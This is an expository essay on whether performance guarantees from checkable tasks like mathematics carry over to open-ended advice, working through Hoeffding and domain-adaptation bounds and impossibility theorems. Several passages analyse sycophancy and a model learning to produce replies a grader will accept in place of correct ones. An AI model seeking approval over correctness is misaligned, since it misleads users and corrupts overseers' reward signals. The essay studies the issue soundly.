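# Can performance guarantees carry across domains in language model training?

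## What a guarantee is, and what changes between checkable tasks and advice

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training uses *verifiable tasks*, whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. People also ask the finished model for *open-ended advice* about what to do or think, such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister or whether to take a job in another city. No program can check this advice, which has no reference answer and often no outcome that anybody observes.

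Does a good record on the checkable tasks support any claim about the advice? Machine learning researchers call the general form of this question domain adaptation. The *source domain* is the set of tasks on which they trained or tested a model and know its score, and the *target domain* is the set of tasks they want to make a claim about.

### The guarantee that works within one domain

Suppose someone draws 1,000 problems at random from a large archive of competition mathematics, gives them to a model, and counts 820 correct answers. How far can 82% lie from the model's accuracy on the whole archive? An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 settles this. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the form that applies to test scores. With probability at least 1 − δ,

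$$|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here n is the number of test problems and δ is how much risk of an unlucky draw the tester will accept. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. So with 95% confidence, the true accuracy is within 4.3 points of the measured one, between 77.7% and 86.3%.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size, its training or the difficulty of the problems. Each problem is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up heads when the model is right, and the inequality limits how far the share of heads in n tosses can stray from the coin's true bias. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 problems. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose. In an example of Langford's, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 cases. The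 inequality puts its true error rate between 26% and 50% at 90% confidence, and an exact calculation narrows that range to 30% to 47%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this approach to language models by treating the questions in a benchmark as draws from a larger, unseen population. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

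The result depends on three assumptions. The test problems must be independent random draws from the distribution that the claim covers. The rule for judging answers correct must stay the same. And the developers must finalize the model before anyone sees its test results.

Langford calls independent draws the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. Even in the tutorial's own example of forecasting rain, the assumption holds only roughly, because the days must be well apart before one can treat them as separate draws. Each draw pairs an input with its correct output, so the distribution includes the labelling rule, which decides whether an answer is right. Changing what counts as correct therefore changes the distribution, even if the inputs stay the same.

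The requirement to fix the model in advance is easy to break without noticing. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, describes checking a saved copy of the model every 40 to 100 training steps and keeping the one that scored best on a development set. This is sensible, but the 4.3-point margin no longer applies to the chosen copy's score on that set, because it may have scored best partly by luck. With 20 saved copies and 1,000 problems, a margin that holds for all 20 at once is 5.8 points. The margin returns to 4.3 points if the chosen copy is tested on a fresh set of the same size.

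### What a domain is

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a distribution of inputs paired with a labelling function that gives each input its correct label. Its example is a spam filter trained on mail that a company's current users received. A new user gets a different mix of mail, so the distribution changes, but the filter should still help as long as people broadly agree on what spam is. If the new user enjoys newsletters that everyone else throws away, the labelling function changes too, and greater accuracy on the old users' mail won't fix that. The paper also bounds the error in the new domain, but the bound depends on important conditions.

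Their labels are yes or no. A language model returns text, and many different texts can be right, so here the labelling rule has to label each pair of request and answer as right or wrong.

Even for verifiable tasks, that verdict comes from a checker, which can be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the true correctness of a solution, which the training process never observes, from the verdict that the checks return. Failing a check is evidence that a program is wrong, but a program can pass and still contain errors that nobody thought to test for. A guarantee about a coding score is therefore only a guarantee about passing the tests. For competition mathematics with an answer key, the gap between passing the check and being correct is small, although a model can still reach the right number by bad reasoning.

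### How developers reward and grade answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into three methods. In one, the model learns to imitate example answers. The other two are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These two methods differ in where the scores come from.

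In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* introduced, the reward comes from an automatic checker. For a school mathematics problem, the checker extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with the reference. A match earns a reward of 10 and a mismatch earns 0, while a separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test.

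A *reward model* replaces the checker where no reference answer exists. It is a second network trained on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick one, and training adjusts the network to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other, and equal scores mean a 50% chance. The finished network can score any answer to any request, but it predicts what people would pick, and Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward* that RLVR needs a reference answer for every prompt, so it can't be used for most conversation.

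A *judge model* is an ordinary language model given instructions to grade answers in an evaluation. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. It instructs the judge to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore their order and length, and to finish with A, B or a tie. Yin and colleagues use a judge of this sort to grade how well a model converses.

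*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews earlier work in which strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. It also describes two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Raw agreement also makes judges look better than they are, because graders can agree by chance. Two graders who each approve nine answers in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement overstated each one's chance-corrected ability to tell good answers from bad by 33 to 41 points.

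### A question about leaving work

Suppose a developer has trained a model on competition mathematics, and it gets 90% of new problems right. A user tells the model that their mother has had a second bad fall and asks whether to leave their job to care for her.

Requests of this general type are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people wanted guidance on what they themselves should do in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's model. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and careers. The mathematics problem and the message about the mother differ in four ways.

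The requests are different. A competition problem is short and contains everything needed to solve it, while the message leaves out the savings, the brother who might help, and what the mother wants. This difference can at least be measured by comparing a set of problems with a set of messages, without knowing the right answer to any of them.

The standard for a good answer also changes, and comparing the questions in the two domains won't reveal that change. In mathematics, answers can be checked against a key, but two sensible friends could disagree about whether the reply about the mother was good advice because they weigh duty, money and the user's own life differently. Part of the standard probably does carry over, since a reply that gets the arithmetic of six months without pay wrong is worse for it. But nobody can tell from a mathematics score how large that part is. Anthropic describes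 both what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it as open questions.

Whether the advice was good is also hard to observe. A user who leaves the job finds out what happens after leaving, but not what would have happened after staying. Anthropic's transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next. The problem is hard because this evidence is missing. With 1,000 trustworthy verdicts on randomly chosen pieces of advice, Hoeffding's inequality would apply to the advice directly and give the same 4.3 points, so no guarantee would need to carry over from another domain.

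Finally, the form of the answer changes. A mathematics checker checks only the final number, and advice has no final number to check. A good reply might run to several paragraphs, ask a question back, or decline to recommend either course, and one careless sentence can spoil it. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user, is a reply that endorses quitting a job the next day with no plan. A model can give that reply and still get 90% on the mathematics, because the mathematics score doesn't measure the quality of its advice.

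### Messy is not the same as hard to verify

People often sum up these differences by calling advice "messy" or "fuzzy", which conflates being hard to define by a rule with being hard to verify. The blog post *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* separates the two using the example of feedback on writing. Its author had found language models useful critics of a complex philosophical piece and wondered whether this showed that their abilities extend to tasks nobody can verify. The post tentatively concludes that it does not. Feedback on writing is messy because nobody could write down a rule for what makes it seem useful to a writer. But it is easy to verify, since the writer can often tell on reading the feedback whether it helped, and can say so. Developers can collect such reactions in bulk and train on them.

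It is much harder to check whether the revised piece gives its readers better-informed views. The post acknowledges that impressive feedback probably goes with better-informed readers to some degree, as it does with human editors, but the correlation may be weak, and the feedback would look just as impressive if it were. The same problem applies to the question about the mother. The user knows within a minute whether the reply felt wise, but it is harder to check whether leaving was wise.

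Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks with an unclear goal from tasks with a clear goal whose achievement is hard to check, and the decision about the job has both problems. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives an example of the second problem alone. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but showing that it benefits the general population would take years, though it could be done with enough money and patience. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues for separating tasks that are merely expensive to verify, because AI will probably take those over sooner. But no amount of money can reveal how one particular user's life would have gone if they had stayed at work. We could learn something about averages from a large trial comparing people who received a model's advice with people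 who did not, but rather little about this user.

### Guarantee, estimate and observed transfer

Claims about the target domain come in three strengths. A *guarantee* is a stated limit on error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. For the running example, it might be that at least 80% of replies to questions like this one meet a given standard, with 95% confidence, provided that certain assumptions hold. Critics can dispute the assumptions or the standard, but if they accept both, they must also accept the limit, allowing for the 5% chance that it fails. Theorists call a correct guarantee *vacuous* if it rules nothing out, such as a proof that the error rate is at most 105%.

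An *estimate* is a best guess at the target score, perhaps based on how earlier models' scores in the two domains correlated. It can be accurate on average without bounding the error for the next model. An *observed transfer* is a past result in which training a model in one domain raised its score in another, as when Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training raised scores on chat benchmarks.

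Observing transfer in several domains does not by itself guarantee transfer in others. Suppose ten experiments find transfer in ten different domains. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to domains, as one does to test problems, would require that the ten were drawn at random from all the domains that matter. But researchers pick domains that have benchmarks, and *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that tasks that are hard to grade seldom make it into benchmarks. Even if the domains had been drawn at random, Langford's bound for a perfect record would still allow transfer to fail, at 95% confidence, in up to 30% of domains, and it would not show whether advice is one of them.

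## Theorems that bound error in a new domain

Past successes in other domains don't guarantee a model's performance at giving advice, but a theorem could if its conditions held. Much of the theory here goes back to two theorems of Ben-David and colleagues. In each, a model's error in the target domain is at most its error in the source domain plus an amount for each way in which the target domain differs.

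Both theorems concern classifiers that answer yes or no, so the discussion of text comes later. In what follows, h is a classifier, D_S and D_T are the distributions of inputs in the source and target domains, and f_S and f_T are the labelling rules in those domains. The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h disagrees with f_S on a random source input, and the target error ε_T(h) is the probability that h disagrees with f_T on a random target input. Similarly, ε_S(h, h′) is the probability that two classifiers h and h′ disagree on a random source input, regardless of which is right.

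### Theorem 1: every difference counts

For any classifier h,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\big\{\mathrm{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathrm{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\big\}$$

The expression in braces measures how much the labelling rules differ. For spam, it is the share of mail that one user would throw away and the other would keep, measured on whichever user's mail gives the smaller share. The variation divergence d₁ compares only the inputs. It is twice the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of inputs, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no inputs in common.

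The proof goes from source to target in two steps. The first replaces the source's labelling rule with the target's but keeps the source inputs, which raises the error of h by at most the difference between the rules. The second replaces the source inputs with the target's, which adds at most d₁.

Nobody can estimate d₁ from samples without knowing something about the distributions in advance. Suppose someone collects 1,000 long messages from a website on Monday and another 1,000 on Tuesday, with no change in the users. Hardly any long message occurs twice, so the set of Monday's exact texts makes up 100% of one sample and about 0% of the other. The measured divergence is therefore about 2, the maximum, even though both samples come from the same distribution. d₁ is also stricter than it needs to be, because it ranges over all sets of inputs, including sets that no classifier of the kind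 in use would ever get wrong as a group.

### Theorem 2: only some differences count

The second theorem fixes a class H of classifiers, for example all the linear classifiers that work from counts of 1,600 common words. The sets that matter are those on which a member of H can be wrong in the target domain. Finding them would take the target's labels, which are missing. So Ben-David and colleagues use a substitute that needs no labels, the sets on which two members of H disagree. They write HΔH for the collection of these disagreements, and define the *HΔH-divergence* as

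$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h' \in H}\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|$$

It is large if H contains two classifiers that nearly always agree in one domain and often disagree in the other. It never exceeds d₁.

One more quantity stands in for the difference between the labelling rules. The *ideal joint error* is the lowest total of source and target error that any single member of H can reach:

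$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,\big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

Now take m unlabelled inputs from each domain and write d̂ for the divergence between the two samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The square root is a sampling term that accounts for the risk that the samples misrepresent their domains. Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is, defined as the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts, v is 1,601. The sampling term is about 9.7 (970 percentage points) with 5,000 inputs from each domain, and 0.86 (86 points) with a million. Reducing it to 5 points would take around 420 million inputs from each domain.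 The examples below leave this term out, as if there were unlimited unlabelled inputs.

### The proof

If two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers to an input, a third classifier must disagree with one of them. The rate at which two classifiers disagree is therefore at most the sum of their rates of disagreement with a third. The argument rests on this triangle inequality, which also holds when a labelling rule replaces any of the three classifiers. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

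1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*). If h gets a target input wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too, or the two disagree.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|. This replaces disagreement on target inputs with disagreement on source inputs, plus whatever difference the replacement makes.
3. |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH. The divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair in H, and h and h* are one of the pairs.
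4. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). If both classifiers are right about a source input, they agree on it, so every disagreement involves at least one error.
5. Putting these together gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two errors sum to λ.

Substituting the measured divergence for the true one brings in the sampling term and completes the proof.

### Telling the domains apart

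The divergence has a convenient interpretation. Mix the two unlabelled samples together and train a classifier to guess which domain each input came from. If the best such classifier in HΔH wrongly assigns a share e_S of the source inputs and a share e_T of the target inputs, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} = 1 - (e_S + e_T)$$

The divergence is zero when a domain classifier can only guess, and so errs on half of each sample, and it is 2 when the classifier makes no errors.

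Suppose a classifier decides whether a review is favourable, and the two domains are similar, such as reviews of kitchenware and reviews of electronics. Its source error is 5%, the best domain classifier mislabels 45% of the reviews from each domain, and λ is 3%. Half the divergence is then 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 10%, so the target error is at most 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%. This bound is useful, although the true error may well be closer to 6%.

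The 18% is a guarantee only if someone has shown that the best domain classifier in HΔH errs on 45% of each side. Training one with that error rate shows only that half the divergence is at least 10%, since a better one might exist. Finding the best is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, and in their own experiments they use a stand-in that can only understate the divergence.

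This difficulty disappears for mathematics and advice, because a single perfect domain classifier is enough to show that the divergence is at its maximum. The theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions, so in both domains the model's task here is to read a request with a proposed answer and decide whether the answer is acceptable. Competition problems look nothing like messages about a mother's fall, and any class rich enough to include language models can tell them apart without error, which makes half the divergence equal to 1. With a source error of 5%, the upper bound on error in the new domain is 5% + 100% + λ, which is at least 105%.

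Even if more training on mathematics reduced the source error from 5% to zero, the bound would still be at least 100%. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper about adapting robot models that uses Theorem 2 as a "structural analogy", points out that the divergence is a property of the two domains and that further training doesn't shrink it.

The bound stops being useful long before the domains are perfectly separable. Random guessing gives an error of 50% on any yes-or-no task, so a bound above 50% is no help. With a source error of 5% and λ of 3%, the bound exceeds 50% once the best domain classifier mislabels fewer than 29% of the examples from each domain.

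### Why a smaller class doesn't help

The divergence depends on H, so choosing a less capable class may reduce it. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intertwined samples. A linear classifier can't separate them but a nonlinear one mostly can, so the divergence between the two domains is low for the linear class and high for the nonlinear one.

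But the theorem only covers members of H, so H has to include the model in question, and a smaller class also tends to have a larger λ. In the extreme case, H contains only that model. The divergence is then zero, because a model never disagrees with itself, and λ is the model's source error plus its target error. Theorem 2 therefore bounds the target error by itself plus twice the source error, which is trivially true and useless as a guarantee.

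λ is awkward for another reason, which is that measuring it takes target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of these to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. They expected λ to be negligible in their own experiments because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. There is no such easy argument for mathematics and advice. A rich class may well include a model that judges both well, which would make λ small, but that is a hope about advice and not something the mathematics scores establish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the bound as "not a magic transfer theorem", since making the inputs look alike achieves nothing if no single classifier does well in both domains. Many later bounds have the same weakness. Of the 24 entries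 in the table of bounds that Redko and colleagues compiled, which includes a few of the PAC-Bayes type, 16 contain a term that nobody can estimate from the data at hand.

### What happened with real reviews

Ben-David and colleagues experimented with Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics, using 1,600 labelled reviews for each type of product. They trained linear classifiers on the other products and tested them on clothing. The theory failed as a source of numerical guarantees, because the estimated distance from clothing was by itself well above one half for books and DVDs.

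The bound was far too large to serve as a ceiling on error, but it was a fairly good guide to which source domain to use, because classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing. This ranking is an estimate in the sense of the previous section. It comes from five kinds of product review and is not evidence that the ranking would hold between mathematics and advice. *ODD* (2025), a paper on predicting a model's performance after its inputs change, notes that such bounds usually can't be used to determine target performance because divergences are difficult to estimate.

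Another version of the theorem covers developers who have some target labels, and it can be used to work out the best mix of source and target data for training. With values chosen to resemble the review experiments, the best mix left out the source data entirely once about 3,130 labelled target reviews were available. Beyond that point, adding even an infinite number of source reviews would make the bound worse.

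### When the model writes text

Step 4 of the proof assumes that two right answers must be the same, which is true of yes-or-no answers but not of a language model's replies. Asked about the mother who has fallen, one model might suggest three months of unpaid leave and another might suggest keeping the job and paying for a carer, and both replies could be good. If two models always answer well but never in the same words, they disagree 100% of the time with a combined error rate of 0%. Step 4 fails here because it requires the disagreement rate to be no higher than the combined error rate.

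The same problem arises in mathematics. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, observe that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ only in how they are written. This is easy to fix by comparing only the final numbers. Step 4 then holds again, because it needs right answers to be unique only in the source domain. But the two good models now agree on all of the mathematics and none of the advice. That is the largest difference step 3 allows for, so half the divergence is back at 1.

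Allowing several right answers complicates the theory even within one domain. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from examples when a prediction counts as an error only if it falls outside the set of correct answers. One of its constructions has three possible answers and two cases. In the first case, answer 1 is right for every input, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. In the second, 2 and 3 are right for every input and 1 never is. A learner who sees the full set of right answers to one input knows which case it is in and can answer every later input correctly. A learner who sees only one right answer per input, from a demonstrator who never shows answer 1, can't tell the two cases apart, however many examples it gets.

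Their positive results assume a cap on how many answers can be right for one input. They prove that without a cap, no dimension that depends only on finite subclasses, as the VC dimension does, can characterize which classes are learnable. It is hard to see what the cap would be when the input is a request for advice.

### The bound that survives

There is a cruder argument that works for text, because it never compares one answer with another. Joshi and colleagues score a text generator by its expected reward. Draw a request at random, let the model write an answer, and award 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if not. The average award is the model's accuracy, and any number of different answers can earn a 1. For each request x, the model has some probability s(x) of writing an acceptable answer. Then

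$$\big|\,\mathrm{E}_{x \sim D_T}[s(x)] - \mathrm{E}_{x \sim D_S}[s(x)]\,\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(D_S, D_T)$$

where TV is the total-variation distance, half of the d₁ in Theorem 1, so it runs from 0 to 1. To see why this holds, think of turning the source distribution into the target distribution by moving probability from some requests to others. TV is the amount that has to move. Since s(x) always lies between 0 and 1, moving one percentage point of probability changes the average by at most one point. The inequality assumes one standard of acceptability for both domains. If the standards differ on the same request, the difference comes on top, as in Theorem 1.

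Papers on language models already use bounds of this form. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) combines one with Hoeffding's inequality to turn a score on a finite sample into a limit on error under a different distribution. Its version adds twice the total variation (TV) because it allows negative losses, but for error rates it is enough to add TV once. With 95% confidence, the model that solved 820 of 1,000 problems would have a target error of at most 18% + 3.9% + TV. The margin is 3.9 points, rather than the 4.3 of the earlier example, because only the upper limit on error matters here.

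For mathematics and advice, TV is 1, because the set of all competition problems has probability 1 in one domain and 0 in the other. The ceiling is again above 100%. A small overlap lowers it only slightly. If a tenth of the target requests came from the mathematics archive and the rest asked for advice, TV would be 0.9, and a model with a true source error of 5% would have a ceiling of 95%. In effect, the bound counts every request that the source domain doesn't cover as an error.

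*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant that replaces total variation with the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. This divergence is infinite whenever the test includes questions that could never occur in training. Le and colleagues therefore argue for training on several rephrasings of each problem, so that a differently worded test question no longer falls outside what the model has seen.

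These bounds hold for text, but their larger weakness is that they don't distinguish a near domain from a remote one. Two years of the same mathematics competition with no repeated problem have a total-variation distance of 1, the same as mathematics and advice. The HΔH-divergence was designed to be sensitive to similarity, but the proof of its bound relies on right answers being unique, so the bound fails for text, where several answers can be right.

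### The discrepancy distance

Perhaps the fault lies in treating answers as simply the same or different. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, allow a graded comparison. They replace disagreement with a loss L(y, y′), a number for how far apart two answers are, such as the difference between two predicted prices. Write L_S(h, h′) for the average loss between two models on source inputs, and L_T(h, h′) for the same average on target inputs. The *discrepancy distance* is the largest difference between the two averages that any pair of models in H can produce:

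$$\mathrm{disc}(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h,h' \in H}\big|L_S(h,h') - L_T(h,h')\big|$$

For yes-or-no answers this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence, so it would still be 10% for the two kinds of review and 100% for mathematics and advice. What changes is the range of tasks and the rest of the bound. Let h_S* be the best model for the source domain and h_T* the best for the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

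$$L_T(h, f_T) \le L_T(h_T^*, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}(D_S, D_T) + L_S(h_S^*, h_T^*)$$

Mohri's lecture slides, *Domain Adaptation*, give a later and tighter version of the bound. In this version, the difference between the two reference models can be measured in either domain, and the bound uses the pair of models that makes it smallest.

This bound can improve on Theorem 2, but often only modestly. Suppose that in the reviews example the same classifier is best for both products, with errors of 1% on the source and 2% on the target, which add up to the λ of 3%. A model with a source error of 5% disagrees with that classifier on between 4% and 6% of source inputs. The new bound on its target error is therefore between 16% and 18%, compared with 18% from Theorem 2. Mansour and colleagues show that in less favourable cases the older bound can be about three times as large as the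 new one.

A graded loss doesn't remove the difficulty for advice. If the loss is the distance in meaning between two replies, "take unpaid leave" is still far from "pay for a carer", though both may be good advice. The new proof has no equivalent of step 4, so it can still hold when there are several right answers, if a reply's error is its distance from the nearest acceptable one. But L_S(h, h_S*) then measures how differently the two models answer, so it can be large even when h solves every problem correctly. The discrepancy also remains at its maximum as long as H contains two models that agree on mathematics but give very different advice.

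### What a vacuous bound leaves open

An upper bound of 105% allows a target error of 2% or of 90%, so none of this shows that skill at mathematics fails to carry over to advice.

The ceiling is so high because Theorem 2 covers every member of H at once. A class that can separate the two domains perfectly will normally also include a classifier that judges all the mathematics correctly, recognises other requests, and gives the wrong verdict on them. Its source error is zero and its target error is 100%, so no ceiling that covers it can be lower than 100%. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such a model. But we can't use source scores and unlabelled requests to tell it apart from a model that is excellent in both domains, so ruling it out requires a further assumption.

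Models can improve in domains where these bounds give no guarantee. Le and colleagues trained four small models on 7,498 high-school mathematics problems and tested them on several benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Their own bound is infinite on GPQA-Diamond, with or without rephrasings of the training problems, because rephrasing a mathematics problem doesn't turn it into a chemistry question. Yet adding the rephrasings raised the share of questions that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, averaged over GPQA-Diamond and a second benchmark from outside competition mathematics. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so this transfer was observed only between tasks with checkable answers, and transfer to giving advice remains untested.

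## The assumptions the theorems need, and proofs that they cannot be dropped

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to help with advice, because they have to cover every model that does well on the mathematics. For several natural combinations of assumptions, theorists have proved that no learning method can do better with the same information.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a model to decide whether an answer to a request is acceptable, using verdicts on competition mathematics. Those verdicts could come from a rule that an answer is acceptable if it is right, or from a rule that it is acceptable if the grader will accept it. With an accurate answer key, both rules give the same verdict on every final number. They can give different verdicts on the question about the mother who has fallen, where a hurried grader might accept a warm, confident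 reply that only supports what the user already wanted to do.

Take the extreme case first. Call the rules g and g′, and suppose that they agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Any verdict on a target input is then wrong under exactly one of them, so for every classifier h,

$$\varepsilon_T(h; g) + \varepsilon_T(h; g') = 1$$

where ε_T(h; g) is the target error of h if g is the true rule. At least one of the two errors is 50% or more, which is no better than tossing a coin. More mathematics problems don't help, because each labelled problem is exactly as probable under one rule as under the other. Unlabelled advice requests don't help either. Someone who starts out thinking g three times as likely as g′ should still think so after ten million problems.

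Being right and being accepted surely coincide for much advice. If the two rules disagree on a share q of target inputs, a model's error rates under the two rules add up to at least q, so at least one of them is q/2 or more. If q were 30%, no method that learns only from mathematics could guarantee an error below 15% without first ruling out one of the rules. Measuring q requires trustworthy verdicts on advice.

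The argument also applies to a model that writes its answers. On every mathematics problem, a model that tries to give correct replies earns the same reward as one that tries to give replies the grader will accept, so the developer cannot tell from the rewards which model it has.

Imperfect checkers make this problem worse. When a faulty program passes its tests, the recorded verdict matches the second rule and contradicts the first, so a learner that fits the recorded verdicts more closely moves towards the wrong rule.

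None of this shows that training on mathematics produces a model that seeks approval. Among rules that fit the data equally well, every training method favours some over others. This is called its inductive bias, and it may well favour the rule we want. But that has to be established by experiments on the training method, because the mathematics scores would be the same whichever rule the model learned.

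### Three assumptions, and the pairs that fail

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of argument into theorems. Their learner receives any number of labelled source inputs and any number of unlabelled target inputs, and returns a classifier. They examined three assumptions that might let it succeed:

- *Covariate shift*: only the mix of inputs changes, so an input that occurs in both domains has the same label in both.
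- *Small divergence*: the inputs of the two domains look alike to the class of classifiers H.
- *Small λ*: some single classifier in H does well in both domains.

The HΔH bound of the previous section shows that small divergence and small λ are together enough. The impossibility theorems show that neither assumption can be dropped, even if we assume covariate shift instead. Whether we pair covariate shift with small divergence or with small λ, for every learner and sample size there is a case that satisfies both assumptions and in which the learner's target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

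An example shows why small divergence is not enough. The source domain is the odd numbers from 0 to 1,999, and the target domain is the even ones. H consists of the threshold classifiers, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 from the cut-off upwards. Any two of these disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, in which the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one. Each domain has 1,000 numbers, so the shares of the two domains that fall in the run differ by at most 0.1%, and half the divergence is therefore only 0.1%. Covariate shift also holds, because no number belongs to both domains.

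Suppose every odd number has the label 0. The learner would naturally conclude that every number has the label 0. It sees the same data whether the even numbers are all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. If they are labeled 0, it makes no errors. If they are labeled 1, it is wrong about every target input, and λ is 99.9%.

The other theorem concerns a small λ without a small divergence, which is closer to the situation with mathematics and advice. In one example, inputs lie along a line and the target domain is confined to the top 1%. In the source domain, the bottom 97% of the line is labelled 1, the next 2% is labelled 0, and the top 1% is labelled 1. Source and target inputs alternate within that top 1%, so they never coincide. A classifier that outputs 1 below the 97% mark and 0 above it misclassifies 1% of the source and outputs 0 for every target input. A classifier that outputs 1 everywhere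 misclassifies 2% of the source. If all the target labels are 0, the first classifier makes λ equal to 1%, and if they are all 1, the second makes it 2%. λ is small either way, but the learner can't tell which classifier to use.

Similarly, a class of language models may contain one model that gives right answers in both mathematics and advice, and another that gives acceptable-looking answers in both. Whether we require advice to be right or only to look acceptable, some model meets that standard and also solves the mathematics. λ is therefore small under either standard, so a small λ doesn't help us pick the model.

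Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in their setting, since it can't replace either of the other assumptions and adds nothing once both hold. Mathematics and advice also satisfy it trivially, because no request about a sick parent appears in a mathematics archive, so the assumption holds whatever good advice turns out to be. A developer who argues that "the standard for a good answer doesn't change" means something stronger, that one recognisable principle governs both domains and that the model has learned it.

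### Are the counterexamples too contrived?

Labels that alternate between odd and even numbers are not much like real data, but adaptation can also be hard under far more favourable conditions. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied the case where one labelling rule covers both domains and every target input is also reasonably common in the source. They found that the number of examples a learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

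Redko and colleagues give the exact statement. Suppose that the target labels are all the same, so that a single labelled target example would settle the whole problem, and that each target input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. If there are N possible inputs, the learner wants a target error of at most ε, and it accepts a probability δ of failure, then no method works for every such case unless

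$$\text{labelled source examples} + \text{unlabelled target examples} \ge \sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,N}$$

With a trillion possible inputs and both ε and δ at 5%, that comes to about 894,000 examples. The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem. Suppose half of the source inputs have the label 1 and half have the label 0, and the target consists of one of these halves. The learner has to find out which. A single target input that also appears in the labelled sample would be enough, but such overlaps are rare until the sample sizes approach the square root of N.

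A trillion possible inputs is very few for a system that reads text. Assuming that nearby inputs have similar labels, as similar requests usually do, doesn't remove the difficulty. Redko and colleagues report a version of the result for smooth labelling rules in which the required number of examples still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With a smoothness constant of 2, 50 dimensions and the same ε and δ, it is about 760 billion. One trustworthy label from the target domain would replace all those examples from elsewhere. These are worst cases, and ordinary problems may be much easier.

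### Making the two domains look alike

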